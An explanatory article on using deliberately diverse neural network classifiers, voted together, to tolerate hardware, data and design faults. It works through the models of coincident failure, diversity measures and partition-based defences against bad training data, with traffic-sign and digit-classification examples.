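# Diverse redundant neural networks for fault tolerance

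## Faults in neural networks and why identical copies are not enough

Diverse redundancy is a way to build a dependable system from imperfect neural networks. A designer runs several networks on the same task, makes them differ on purpose, and combines their outputs so that a fault in one network does not make the whole system fail. The method draws on two older practices. Engineers of aircraft and railway controls run spare computers side by side in case one breaks, and machine-learning researchers combine several networks because the group often gives better answers than its members. The method is best suited to tasks where a wrong output can hurt somebody and no person has time to check it, such as reading traffic signs in a moving car.

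Such a car carries a camera and a classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as stop, give way, speed limit 30 and speed limit 80. A neural network classifier consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to the result. The network's architecture is the number of layers and units and the pattern of connections between them. The weights are the numbers on those connections, often millions of them. To set the weights, developers collect training data, which are pictures of signs labelled with the right category. A training algorithm goes through the pictures many times, adjusting the weights a little whenever the output differs from the label. After training, the weights stay fixed. For a new picture, the network returns one score per category,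 perhaps 0.91 for "speed limit 30" and 0.06 for "speed limit 80", and the car acts on the highest.

### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong internal state, and a failure occurs when that state reaches the user as a wrong output.

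Suppose a cosmic ray hits a memory chip in the car and turns a 0 into a 1 in one stored weight. The flipped bit is the fault. On the next picture a unit that uses this weight computes a wrong number, which is the error. If the wrong number shifts the scores so far that "speed limit 80" overtakes "speed limit 30", the classifier has failed. Very often it will not: the top score drops from 0.91 to 0.88 and the car still reads the sign correctly. A fault can also lie dormant, causing no error at all until the right input activates it. (What machine-learning papers usually call an error, a wrong answer, is a failure in this vocabulary.)

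Some faults in a sign classifier arise in the hardware while the car is on the road. Radiation or a disturbance in the power supply can flip a bit without damaging the chip, and the fault disappears once the system writes the correct value back. Other hardware faults are permanent and come from manufacturing defects or wear. For example, a memory cell stuck at 1 will corrupt every weight stored in it until somebody replaces the part.

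The remaining kinds of fault are present before the car is first driven. A person labelling pictures may have marked a few hundred 80 signs as 30 signs, or nobody may have collected pictures of signs under snow. The software framework, the library of code that developers use to build and run networks, may contain a bug, such as one that crops every picture slightly wrongly before the network receives it. Machida, in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019), lists wrong labels and faulty implementations among the things that make such systems unreliable.

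A network can also get pictures wrong when its chips, labels and code are all in order. Sharkey and Sharkey (1997), in *Combining diverse neural nets*, explain why this is normal. A training set is only a sample of the task, and many different rules fit the sample equally well. Training settles on one that agrees with the true rule on the training pictures and most others but differs from it somewhere, say on a 30 sign with a sticker across the 3. The fault is the difference between the rule the network learned and the rule its developers wanted, and nobody can point to a defective part. It stays dormant until the car passes a sign on which the two rules disagree.

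### Three identical copies

The classic defence against broken hardware is triple modular redundancy (TMR). Three identical copies perform the same computation, and a component called the voter passes on the result that at least two of them share. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) analysed the scheme for space and military computers that nobody could repair during operation, and traced the basic idea to the mathematician John von Neumann. In the car, three separate processors would each run their own copy of the trained network on the same camera picture. If a flipped bit changes one output to "speed limit 80", the other two still give "speed limit 30", and the voter passes on "speed limit 30".

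Voting circuits can fail too, so Lyons and Vanderkulk tripled them along with the modules. They also showed that redundancy only helps parts that are already fairly reliable, because a module that works less than half the time is less reliable in triplicate than alone. Their example computer had a 37 percent chance of surviving its mission, so tripling it as a single block would have made it less reliable. They instead divided the computer into many small modules and voted after each one. With 67 modules and voting circuits that were 99.9 percent reliable, its chance of survival rose to 95 percent, and the hardware grew to 3.2 times its original size.

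This arithmetic assumes, as Lyons and Vanderkulk state, that the modules fail independently, so a failure in one does not change the probability of a failure in another. The assumption is a reasonable starting point for random hardware faults on separate chips, because a particle that strikes one processor does not affect the other two. Three identical copies can therefore mask a bit flip or a permanent defect in one of them. After a permanent defect, however, the system has no spare left, and a second defect in another copy can destroy the correct majority. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can hide this loss of redundancy, which is why practical designs also report the disagreement and have the faulty part repaired or shut out.

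Voting does not catch the other faults. If the network learned from its training labels that a certain kind of 80 sign means 30, all three copies give the same wrong answer because they hold the same weights. The missing snow pictures, the cropping bug and the sticker on the 3 also affect all three copies in the same way. Machida notes that repeating one model cannot improve the reliability of the output, because the same input leads each copy to the same mistake. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several versions fail at once from a single cause. Because the three outputs agree, even a voter that checks for disagreement cannot detect the failure.

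The division between the two groups of faults is not exact. Some software bugs appear only under conditions that are hard to reproduce, such as an unlucky order of events, and for these Avižienis and colleagues report that identical channels have proved adequate if the system can return to an earlier state and try again. Some hardware faults are in the design of a processor and so in every chip of that type. Whether identical copies are enough depends on whether they share the fault. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, conclude the same for systems without neural networks, finding that redundancy protects against physical failures of single channels but not against design faults that all the channels repeat. They add that this is why designers of nuclear plant protection commonly use parallel channels that differ from one another.

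### N-version programming

Software engineers met this problem first. Copies of a program contain the same bugs, so engineers tried N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and compares their results or takes a vote. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) traces the idea of checking one computation against a dissimilar one to the nineteenth century and Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. The modern form dates from the 1970s.

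Some real systems use diverse designs. Powell and colleagues describe how each flight control computer of the Airbus A320 has two halves that receive the same inputs but run differently designed programs. One half drives the control surfaces and the other checks it. If their results diverge, the computer cuts off its own output and another computer takes over. Two types of computer, with different processors and from different manufacturers, share control of the aircraft's pitch, so there are four different programs for that job. The system that controls rail traffic at Rome's Termini station combines diverse design with majority voting. Its three sections vote as in TMR, but different teams wrote their software in dissimilar languages and coded the data differently.

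The method is expensive. Powell and colleagues cite one working system for which fault tolerance added 42 to 71 percent to the cost of development, from functional specification to system test. It is also doubtful how much reliability the method adds. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, ran 27 independently written versions through a million tests and found substantially more joint failures than independence would predict. Nor can the method protect against a wrong specification, since every team that follows it will write a wrong program.

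### Neural networks as versions

In the 1990s several researchers saw that neural networks might suit the idea better than hand-written programs do. Combining networks was already known to improve them. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, showed that an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined, makes fewer mistakes on new inputs than a single network. They listed fault-tolerant computing among their keywords, but their aim was better classification, and in their abstract they described ensembles of "similar" networks. In 1997 Sharkey and Sharkey observed that most researchers working on ensembles had not considered them from the standpoint of N-version programming. They proposed treating an ensemble as a case of reliability through redundancy, and tested this on networks that diagnosed combustion faults in a simulated ship's engine.

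Partridge and Yates argued in *Data-Defined Problems and Multiversion Neural-Net Systems* (1997) that a second network is cheaper than a second hand-written program, because the program needs a second team and the network needs mainly computer time. They also argued that developers can engineer diversity in networks. The starting conditions of training determine where a network will fail, and a developer can set them deliberately, whereas nobody can control how a team of programmers will misunderstand a task. Sharkey and Sharkey thought networks were less prone to the shared misunderstandings that cause separate teams to make the same mistake.

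However, a neural network has no written specification, and the training data takes its place. Three networks trained on the same mislabelled signs are like three teams working from the same wrong specification, no matter how much they differ in other ways.

An ensemble can improve reliability even when one of its members is more accurate alone. Partridge and Yates trained 132 networks to recognise distorted printed letters, then selected groups of nine that failed on different letters as far as possible. In their best group, the average member classified 79.81 percent of 4,000 test letters correctly, the majority vote reached 85.87 percent, and the best single member scored 88.62 percent. That member alone would have been the better choice for accuracy, but a designer who expects hardware to break has a reason to keep the other eight as backup. These figures come from healthy networks, so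 they don't measure how well the nine would have withstood a fault. Selecting for diversity can also favour inaccurate networks, because a network that is wrong most of the time can easily differ from the others. One of the nine classified only 33.77 percent of the letters correctly.

The two goals also count mistakes differently. An ensemble built for accuracy succeeds if the number of wrong answers falls, wherever the improvement comes from. For reliability, the inputs that defeat several networks together matter most. Sharkey and Sharkey rank ensembles by this standard, always with respect to a given set of test inputs:

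- Level 1: no input defeats more than one network, so a majority vote among three or more is always right.
- Level 2: some inputs defeat several networks, but the majority is still right every time. This takes at least five networks.
- Level 3: the majority is sometimes wrong, though for every input at least one network has the correct answer.
- Level 4: some inputs defeat every network.

They note that an ensemble at level 4 can still improve accuracy but can never be reliable. In the car, the ensemble might misread fewer signs overall, but every network might still misread the same snow-covered stop sign.

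A system built for safety can also treat disagreement among its networks as a warning, refuse to answer and let the car slow down, whereas an ensemble built for accuracy has to settle on an answer for each picture. The A320's computer similarly disconnects itself when its two halves disagree.

Work on reliability has continued under the name of N-version machine learning, which Machida proposed as an architecture in 2019. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives the networks unequal votes. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) introduces two measures of reliability for object detection, in which the network must also locate each object in the picture.

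### What a designer can vary

A developer can make the versions differ in four ways. The versions can be trained on different data, such as different collections of sign pictures. They can have different parameters, which include the random initial weights and the settings of the training algorithm. They can use different kinds of classifier, including neural networks with different architectures and classifiers that are not neural networks. Finally, they can receive different inputs. The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System* gives the example of a car with two cameras that photograph the same traffic signal from slightly different angles, with each picture going to a separate classifier.

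Each of these methods leaves the versions with some possible sources of failure in common. Networks that differ only in their starting weights still share every wrong label and framework bug. Separate training sets can keep a labelling mistake out of some versions, unless every set contains it, but they don't protect against framework bugs. A different classifier helps against those bugs only if it also runs on different code. With two cameras, even a single trained network can give two different answers, because a sticker that hides the 3 on a sign from one angle may leave it legible from the other. But a network trained without snow-covered signs may well misread both pictures.

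## How shared failures limit a majority vote

Suppose that three versions of the sign classifier each misread 1 percent of pictures. How often their majority vote is wrong depends on how often they misread the same pictures. Analysts usually start by assuming that failures are independent, as Lyons and Vanderkulk did for hardware, so the probability that two versions misread the same picture is the product of their individual error rates.

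Write p for the probability that a version fails. The vote goes wrong if at least two versions fail. A given pair fails while the third version is right with probability p²(1 − p), and three versions form three pairs. All three fail with probability p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, so the vote would misread one picture in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single version. A vote among five such versions would misread about one in 100,000.

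The same reasoning works for versions with unequal failure rates. Its general form, the Poisson-binomial distribution, gives the probability of each possible number of failures when versions fail independently, each at its own rate. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) uses this distribution as a baseline for studying joint failures. Inaccurate versions often fail together by chance, so testing for dependence requires comparing the number of joint failures with the number expected by chance.

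### Hard and easy inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that teams working independently can still produce versions of a program that fail on the same inputs. Their model is about programs, but it applies equally to networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

The model starts from the population of all versions that a development process could have produced. Each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a random version from this population fails on x. If a developer trained 1,000 networks from different starting weights and 500 misread a picture of a snow-covered sign, the difficulty of that picture would be about 0.5.

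Now pick two versions at random. On a given picture x, the first fails with probability θ(x), and so does the second. Neither pick influences the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². For a fixed picture, then, the failures are independent. On the road nobody knows which picture comes next, and the joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all the pictures the car may meet, weighted by how often it meets them. By a standard identity, this average is

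E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Here E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the failure rate of a single version, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty changes from picture to picture. The first term is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if all pictures are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and two versions fail together more often, on average, than independent versions would.

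If one network misreads a picture, the picture is probably a hard one, so another network is more likely to misread it too. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, show that once one version has failed, the other fails with probability E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ], where θ is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input.

Suppose 1 percent of pictures show snow-covered signs and have a difficulty of 0.5, while all other pictures have a difficulty of 0.005. A single version then fails on 0.995 percent of pictures. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0099 percent of pictures, but the model gives 0.2525 percent, about 25 times as many. Nearly all of these joint failures occur on pictures of snow-covered signs. If one version fails on a picture, the other has about a 25 percent chance of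 failing too, compared with 1 percent when nothing is known about the picture.

The formula from the beginning of the section still holds for a majority vote among three versions on each picture, with θ(x) in place of p, so the overall failure rate is E[3θ² − 2θ³]. In the example this is 0.51 percent, compared with 0.03 percent if failures were independent. The vote still halves the failure rate of a single version, but adding more voters barely lowers it further. Half of all possible versions misread a snow-covered sign, so a majority of any odd number of voters is wrong on such signs half the time, and the overall failure rate can never drop below 0.5 percent.

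Voting makes failure more likely on inputs with a difficulty above 0.5. If 60 percent of possible versions misread a sign, a vote among three gets it wrong 65 percent of the time, and larger groups get it wrong more often still. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting is on average no worse than a single version if no input has a difficulty above 0.5. An average failure rate below 0.5 does not guarantee this, although the independence formula requires nothing more. They also constructed a case in which the failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises with every further pair.

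Even when no input is very hard, the independence formula greatly underestimates the failure rate of a majority vote. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input has a difficulty above 0.1. Using five versions reduces the failure rate about 100-fold, while the formula predicts a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs would take 17 versions, not the five that the formula predicts. Eckhardt and Lee therefore stress that a low failure rate is not evidence of independence.

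These examples use invented difficulties because Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data for estimating real ones. Such data are still scarce for hand-written software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that measuring θ for a single input would take many independently written programs. Estimating θ is easier for neural networks, because a developer can train a hundred of them and count how many misread each test picture. But these counts don't measure the difficulty of kinds of picture that are missing from the test set.

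The model also gives averages over all the versions a process might produce. Two particular networks may happen to fail on completely different pictures, and testing them will give a designer more information about that pair than the model does.

### Versions from different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all versions come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions from different development methods. For programs these could be different languages or ways of testing, and for classifiers they could be different learning algorithms. Each method has its own difficulty function, because a picture that most neural networks misread may be easy for most classifiers of another kind. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B, they fail together with probability

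E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easier than average for B. If it is negative, the two versions would fail together less often than independent ones.

Suppose, in a variation on the snow example, that method A has trouble with snow and method B with stickers. Each kind of obstacle appears on 1 percent of pictures and has a difficulty of 0.5 for the method it troubles, and all other difficulties are 0.005. If no sign has both snow and a sticker, the two versions fail together on 0.0075 percent of pictures, a quarter less than the 0.0099 percent that independence predicts. But if one in ten of the snow-covered signs also has a sticker, the joint failure rate is 0.032 percent, more than three times the independent rate. The covariance changes sign when one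 in a hundred of A's hard pictures is also hard for B, which is the overlap expected by chance. The two versions therefore fail together less often than independence predicts only if their hard pictures overlap less than they would by chance. Any sign that is hard for every method, perhaps because mud covers most of it, makes such a small overlap less likely.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. They found a negative correlation in a second experiment, but researchers had planted the errors in that one, and Littlewood and colleagues call the case rather contrived. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies the model to neural networks and concludes that failures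 will be negatively correlated if two methods have different difficulty functions, but the model does not guarantee this. In the snow and sticker example, the two functions differ on most of the hard pictures, yet an overlap of one in ten is enough to make the covariance positive.

Using different methods can be worthwhile even if the covariance is positive. Littlewood and colleagues expect the difficulty functions of two methods always to differ somewhat, so if both methods produce equally reliable versions, a mixed pair will fail together less often than a pair from one method. This advantage can disappear if the second method is clearly less reliable. Popov and Littlewood expect that some kinds of testing, such as running the versions against each other and correcting the faults this reveals, make each version more reliable only by making the versions more alike. *N-Version Programming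 with Coding Agents* (2026), in which AI agents write the versions, takes its theory of joint failures from both models.

The advantage of mixing methods described so far applies to pairs in which one correct version is enough, as in a nuclear plant where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. A majority vote among three versions needs two to be correct, and diversity can make it fail more often than identical copies would. Suppose versions A and B both fail on 1 percent of pictures, A and C on another 1 percent, and B and C on a third 1 percent. Each version fails on 2 percent of pictures, and no picture makes all three fail. The vote fails on 3 percent, while three identical copies of A would fail on only 2 percent. Littlewood and colleagues warn that such cases exist, and Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods in a two-out-of-three system.

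A majority vote among three versions fails only when at least two of them fail, so it can fail at most 1.5 times as often as the average version. This limit approaches 2 as the number of versions grows, and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives twice the average failure rate as the general bound.

### Three classifiers on the same digits

A 2019 experiment shows how a vote among real classifiers can turn out. In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida trained three kinds of classifier on the same 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, a standard test for image classifiers, and tested them on another 10,000. The first was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes small filters over the picture to pick out local patterns. The second was a random forest, which takes a vote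 among many decision trees, each grown from a random sample of the training data. The third was a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundaries between categories as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

The CNN misread 109 digits, the random forest 293 and the SVM 296. The CNN and the forest shared 82 of these failures, the CNN and the SVM 73, and the forest and the SVM 170. All three classifiers misread the same 66 digits.

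A majority vote fails on each digit that at least two of the three classifiers get wrong. The shared failures of the three pairs add up to 82 + 73 + 170 = 325, but this sum triple-counts the 66 digits that all three got wrong. Counting them once leaves 325 − 2·66 = 193 failures in 10,000 digits, a reliability of 0.9807. The CNN alone has a reliability of 0.9891, so adding the other two classifiers made the result worse. If the three classifiers had failed independently, the vote's reliability would have been 0.9985.

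The following table compares the test results with the Poisson-binomial baseline for the same three failure rates.

| Classifiers that fail | Digits expected under independence | Digits observed | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,317 | 9,561 | right |
| One | 668 | 246 | right |
| Two | 15 | 127 | wrong |
| Three | 0.1 | 66 | wrong |

Both columns total 698 individual failures. If the classifiers failed independently, most of these failures would fall on digits that the other two classifiers read correctly, and the vote would correct them. In the test, the failures were concentrated on fewer digits, many of which two or three classifiers misread. The classifiers also agreed on the right answer more often than independence predicts (first row), because most of the digits were easy for all of them.

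The count of 193 includes every digit that at least two classifiers misread, even if one took it for a 3 and the other for an 8. In that case all three outputs differ, and a voter could return no answer. The vote may therefore output fewer than 193 wrong digits. Eckhardt and Lee count failures in the same cautious way, reasoning that a system with a critical task may have nothing to fall back on when the versions disagree.

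Machida still considers the vote useful. It was more reliable than the random forest (0.9707) or the SVM (0.9704), and a designer may not know in advance which classifier will work best in a new environment.

### When a vote beats the best version

The vote and the CNN were both right or both wrong on all but two groups of digits. In the first group, the CNN failed alone and the forest and the SVM corrected it. The CNN shared 82 of its 109 failures with the forest and 73 with the SVM. Both counts include the 66 digits that all three misread, so the CNN failed alone on 109 − 82 − 73 + 66 = 20 digits. In the second group, the CNN was right but the forest and the SVM both failed and outvoted it. This group contains 170 − 66 = 104 digits. The vote therefore corrected 20 of the CNN's failures and added 104, a net increase of 84, from 109 to 193.

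Machida derives the general condition from this comparison. A vote among three versions beats the best version if the inputs on which only the best version fails outnumber those on which only the other two fail together. A designer can check the condition by counting these inputs in a test set, although the counts may differ on the road.

Machida ran the same three kinds of classifier on 2,520 pictures of Belgian traffic signs, where the CNN failed 130 times, the forest 373 times and the SVM 294 times. The published overlaps imply that a majority vote would have failed 230 times, 100 more than the CNN alone. The vote would have corrected the 9 pictures on which only the CNN failed, but it would have added 109 failures on pictures that the CNN classified correctly and the other two did not. Among the 45 stop signs in the test, the CNN misread three and the vote would have misread six, though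 the exact numbers mean little with so few signs.

In both tests the weaker classifiers failed more than twice as often as the CNN, so they had many chances to outvote it by failing together and few chances to correct it. A majority vote is more likely to help when its members are about equally accurate. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three such classifiers, which identify who is speaking in recordings of city council meetings. They were right 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 percent of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7 percent of the time. All three used the same underlying model but gave it different input. Each classifier made between 24 and 30 percent of its errors alone, which was enough for the vote to beat the best classifier by one percentage point. If the three had failed independently, the vote would have been right about 94 percent of the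 time.

Other recent results are less encouraging. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of small language models as judges of whether an answer is correct. The best panel of three was 89.61 percent accurate, while the best single judge was 89.55 percent accurate and used a third of the computation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, and the best single model 90.5 percent. The average model was right about 75 percent of the time. If 15 models with that accuracy had made errors independently, their majority answer would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

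Manrique and colleagues also looked at which wrong answers the models gave. Each question had three wrong options, but the models that failed on a question chose the same one 87 percent of the time on average. Wrong answers therefore often agree, so a voter cannot rely on disagreement to detect them. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but Manrique and colleagues conclude that no way of combining the answers without outside help can identify the correct one. That conclusion goes further than their test, which covers only simple majority voting.

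### Measures of diversity

Counting joint failures for every combination of versions soon becomes laborious, and researchers have proposed many single-number measures of how much versions differ. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten of them in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*. Most of the measures for a pair of versions use four counts from a test set of n inputs: a, the number both versions get right; b and c, the numbers only the first or only the second gets right; and d, the number both get wrong.

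- Disagreement is (b + c)/n, the share of inputs on which exactly one of the two is right.
- Double fault is d/n, the share on which both fail.
- The Q statistic is (ad − bc)/(ad + bc). It runs from −1 to 1, and its expected value is 0 for independent versions. It is positive if the versions tend to get the same inputs right and negative if they tend to fail on different ones.
- The correlation coefficient has the same numerator as Q, with the square root of (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) underneath. It always has the same sign as Q and is never further from zero.
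- The overlap ratio α is the number of shared failures divided by the size of a failure set. Machida, in the paper that proposed N-version machine learning, divides by the smaller of the two failure sets.

For the digit classifiers these measures take the following values.

| Pair | Disagreement | Double fault | Q | Correlation | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and forest | 0.0238 | 0.0082 | 0.986 | 0.450 | 0.752 |
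| CNN and SVM | 0.0259 | 0.0073 | 0.978 | 0.396 | 0.670 |
| Forest and SVM | 0.0249 | 0.0170 | 0.981 | 0.564 | 0.580 |

The measures disagree on which pair is the most diverse. The forest and the SVM have the most joint failures and the highest correlation, but the lowest overlap ratio. This is because their 170 shared failures are a smaller fraction of the forest's 293 failures than the CNN's shared failures are of its 109. Q is close to 1 for all three pairs, so it barely distinguishes them, even though the forest and the SVM fail together more than twice as often as the other pairs.

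Error coverage is the share of inputs that at least one version gets right. It is 0.9934 for the digit classifiers, because all three misclassify 66 of the 10,000 digits. No method of choosing among the three outputs can be right more often than that. Machida found even higher coverage with three neural networks of different architecture. Adding a version, however bad, cannot lower error coverage, so Machida also reports the share of inputs that all versions get right, which cannot rise as versions are added. For the digits this share is 0.9561. Machida takes the gain in coverage mainly as a reason to use several versions for detecting failures, since any disagreement among them proves that at least one is wrong.

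The entropy of votes measures how evenly the versions split between right and wrong answers. For each input, the number of versions that are right or the number that are wrong, whichever is smaller, is divided by its largest possible value, and the results are averaged over all inputs. With three versions, this is the share of inputs on which they split. The digit classifiers split on 373 digits, which gives an entropy of 0.0373. On 246 of these digits only one classifier failed and the vote was right, and on the other 127 two failed and the vote was wrong. Entropy doesn't distinguish between these two groups. Kuncheva and Whitaker give an extreme example in which each of three classifiers is either always right or always wrong. Entropy is at its maximum whether one classifier is always wrong, so that the vote never fails, or two are, so that it always fails.

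Kuncheva and Whitaker also include a counterpart to Eckhardt and Lee's variance. They calculate the proportion of classifiers that get each input right and take the variance of that proportion over the test set. For seven classifiers that are each right 60 percent of the time, the variance is 0.240 if all seven are identical, 0.034 if they fail independently and 0.004 if their failures are spread almost evenly over the inputs. A low value is better because it means few inputs make most of the classifiers fail.

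Such measures may not help a designer much in choosing versions. After their experiments, Kuncheva and Whitaker had doubts about how useful the measures were for building ensembles. Shipp and Kuncheva, in *Relationships between combination methods and measures of diversity in combining classifiers*, compared ten measures with ten ways of combining three classifiers on two data sets, and their only positive finding concerned double fault and the variance of difficulty. These two unsurprisingly did better, because both respond directly to inputs that several versions get wrong. For a vote among three versions, the double-fault counts of the pairs are the main part of the failure count, as in the sum 82 + 73 + 170.

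*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines redundancy effectiveness as the gain from a majority vote divided by the gain expected if failures were independent. If the digit classifiers failed independently, a vote would gain 2.18 percentage points over the average classifier. The actual gain is 0.40 points, so the effectiveness is about 18 percent. The vote does worse than the CNN alone.

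*Odds Law* (2026) converts correlation into an effective number of independent voters, which is n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) for n voters whose failures have a correlation of γ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The digit classifiers have an average correlation of 0.47, so the three are equivalent to about one and a half, and adding more classifiers with the same correlation could never raise that number much above two. The formula compares how much the share of correct votes fluctuates, not how often the vote fails, but it shows how quickly the benefit of adding versions shrinks.

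Overlap ratios from different papers are comparable only if they use the same divisor. The CNN and the forest share 82 failures, which gives an overlap of 0.0082 when divided by the number of all test samples, 0.752 when divided by the size of the smaller failure set, and 0.280 when divided by the size of the larger one. Machida's study of the digit classifiers defines α as a share of all samples, but the values it lists, such as 0.7523 for this pair, are shares of the smaller failure set. The choice of divisor can also reverse a comparison between pairs. Of the three pairs, the forest and the SVM have the lowest overlap if the divisor is the smaller failure set and the highest if it is the larger one.

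## Varying the training data

Training each version on different data is meant to ensure that a fault in the data, such as a wrong label, affects few enough versions that the others can outvote them. A developer can draw random samples from one collection of pictures, split it into separate parts, have different people collect or label the pictures, or alter the pictures differently for each version.

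### Bootstrap samples

The best-known method is bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating. The developer draws n pictures at random from a collection of n, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some pictures appear several times in the resulting bootstrap sample, and others not at all. Each version trains on its own sample, and the versions vote.

All n draws miss a given picture with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 0.368, when n is large. The picture therefore appears in a version's data with probability about 0.632. Suppose it shows an 80 sign mislabelled as 30. The table gives the chance that this wrong label appears in the data of none, one, two or all three versions. The last column is for disjoint partitions, in which each picture goes to exactly one version.

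| Versions that receive the wrong label | Bagging | Disjoint partitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% |
| One | 26% | 100% |
| Two | 44% | 0% |
| Three | 25% | 0% |

Under bagging, the wrong label ends up in the training data of at least two of the three versions 69 percent of the time. Smaller samples reduce this overlap but don't remove it. If each version trained on an independently chosen random third of the pictures, the figure would still be 26 percent. Two versions that train on the wrong label won't necessarily fail, because one wrong label rarely changes what a network learns about other pictures.

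Bagging can also make neural networks worse. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) points out that a bootstrap sample contains only 63 percent of the distinct training examples. Its ensembles trained every network on the full training set and relied on random starting weights and a random order of examples to make the networks differ. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) compared the two approaches on eight tasks in which networks predict a number. Plain bagging's errors were 3 to 38 percent larger on all eight.

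Bagged versions still have much in common. About 63 percent of the distinct pictures in one version's sample also appear in any other version's sample. All the samples come from one collection, so a kind of picture that nobody collected is missing from every sample, and a mistake the labellers made hundreds of times turns up in all of them.

### Disjoint partitions and a provable bound

Partitioning removes the overlap between samples, but it protects only against small numbers of bad examples. Suppose 300 pictures of the 80 speed-limit sign are labelled 30. If the developer divides the pictures at random among three versions, each version gets about 100 of the mislabelled ones, and the proportion of wrong labels in each part is about the same as in the whole collection. To confine such a mistake to one version, the developer would have to divide the pictures by source, such as labelling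 team or date.

Within that limit, partitioning offers a mathematical guarantee, which bagging provides only in a weaker, probabilistic form. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) developed partitioning as a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data. Because the guarantee holds for the worst examples an attacker could choose, it also covers accidental faults.

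Levine and Feizi's method, DPA, computes a number from each training picture, such as the sum of its pixel values, and divides it by the number of networks, k. The remainder determines which network receives the picture. This rule depends only on the picture itself, so adding or deleting one picture cannot move any other picture to a different network. Training must also be repeatable, so they sort the examples and fix the random numbers in advance. The k networks then vote, and DPA chooses the category with the most votes.

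Adding or removing one training example changes the data of one network and so at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winning category to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result therefore survives any

⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

changes to the training set, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If the runner-up would win a tie, n₂ counts as one higher.) Suppose 50 networks classify a sign, with 35 votes for "speed limit 30", 10 for "speed limit 80" and 5 for other signs. The gap is 25, so no 12 additions or deletions could have changed the answer. A wrong label counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, which makes 6 wrong labels. If the rule for distributing pictures ignores their labels, each wrong label affects only one network, and the answer survives 12.

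The proof requires only that no two networks share a training example, which the developer can ensure. It does not assume that the networks fail independently. The developer can also calculate the bound from the data at hand, without knowing which examples are bad. However, the bound guarantees only that the answer would have been the same without the bad examples. If 35 networks misread a snow-covered sign because none of their training examples showed snow, the guarantee also applies to their wrong answer.

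With three networks, the bound is at most one bad example, and only when all three agree, because one bad example can change a two-to-one vote. For k networks, the bound is at most k/2, so tolerating hundreds of bad examples takes hundreds of networks.

### The price in accuracy

Each additional network leaves fewer examples for the others. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three datasets: the MNIST digits; CIFAR-10, which has small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle; and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 kinds of sign. The last column of the table gives how many training examples can be added or deleted with half of the test pictures still certain to be classified correctly.

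| Data set | Networks | Average network | Vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

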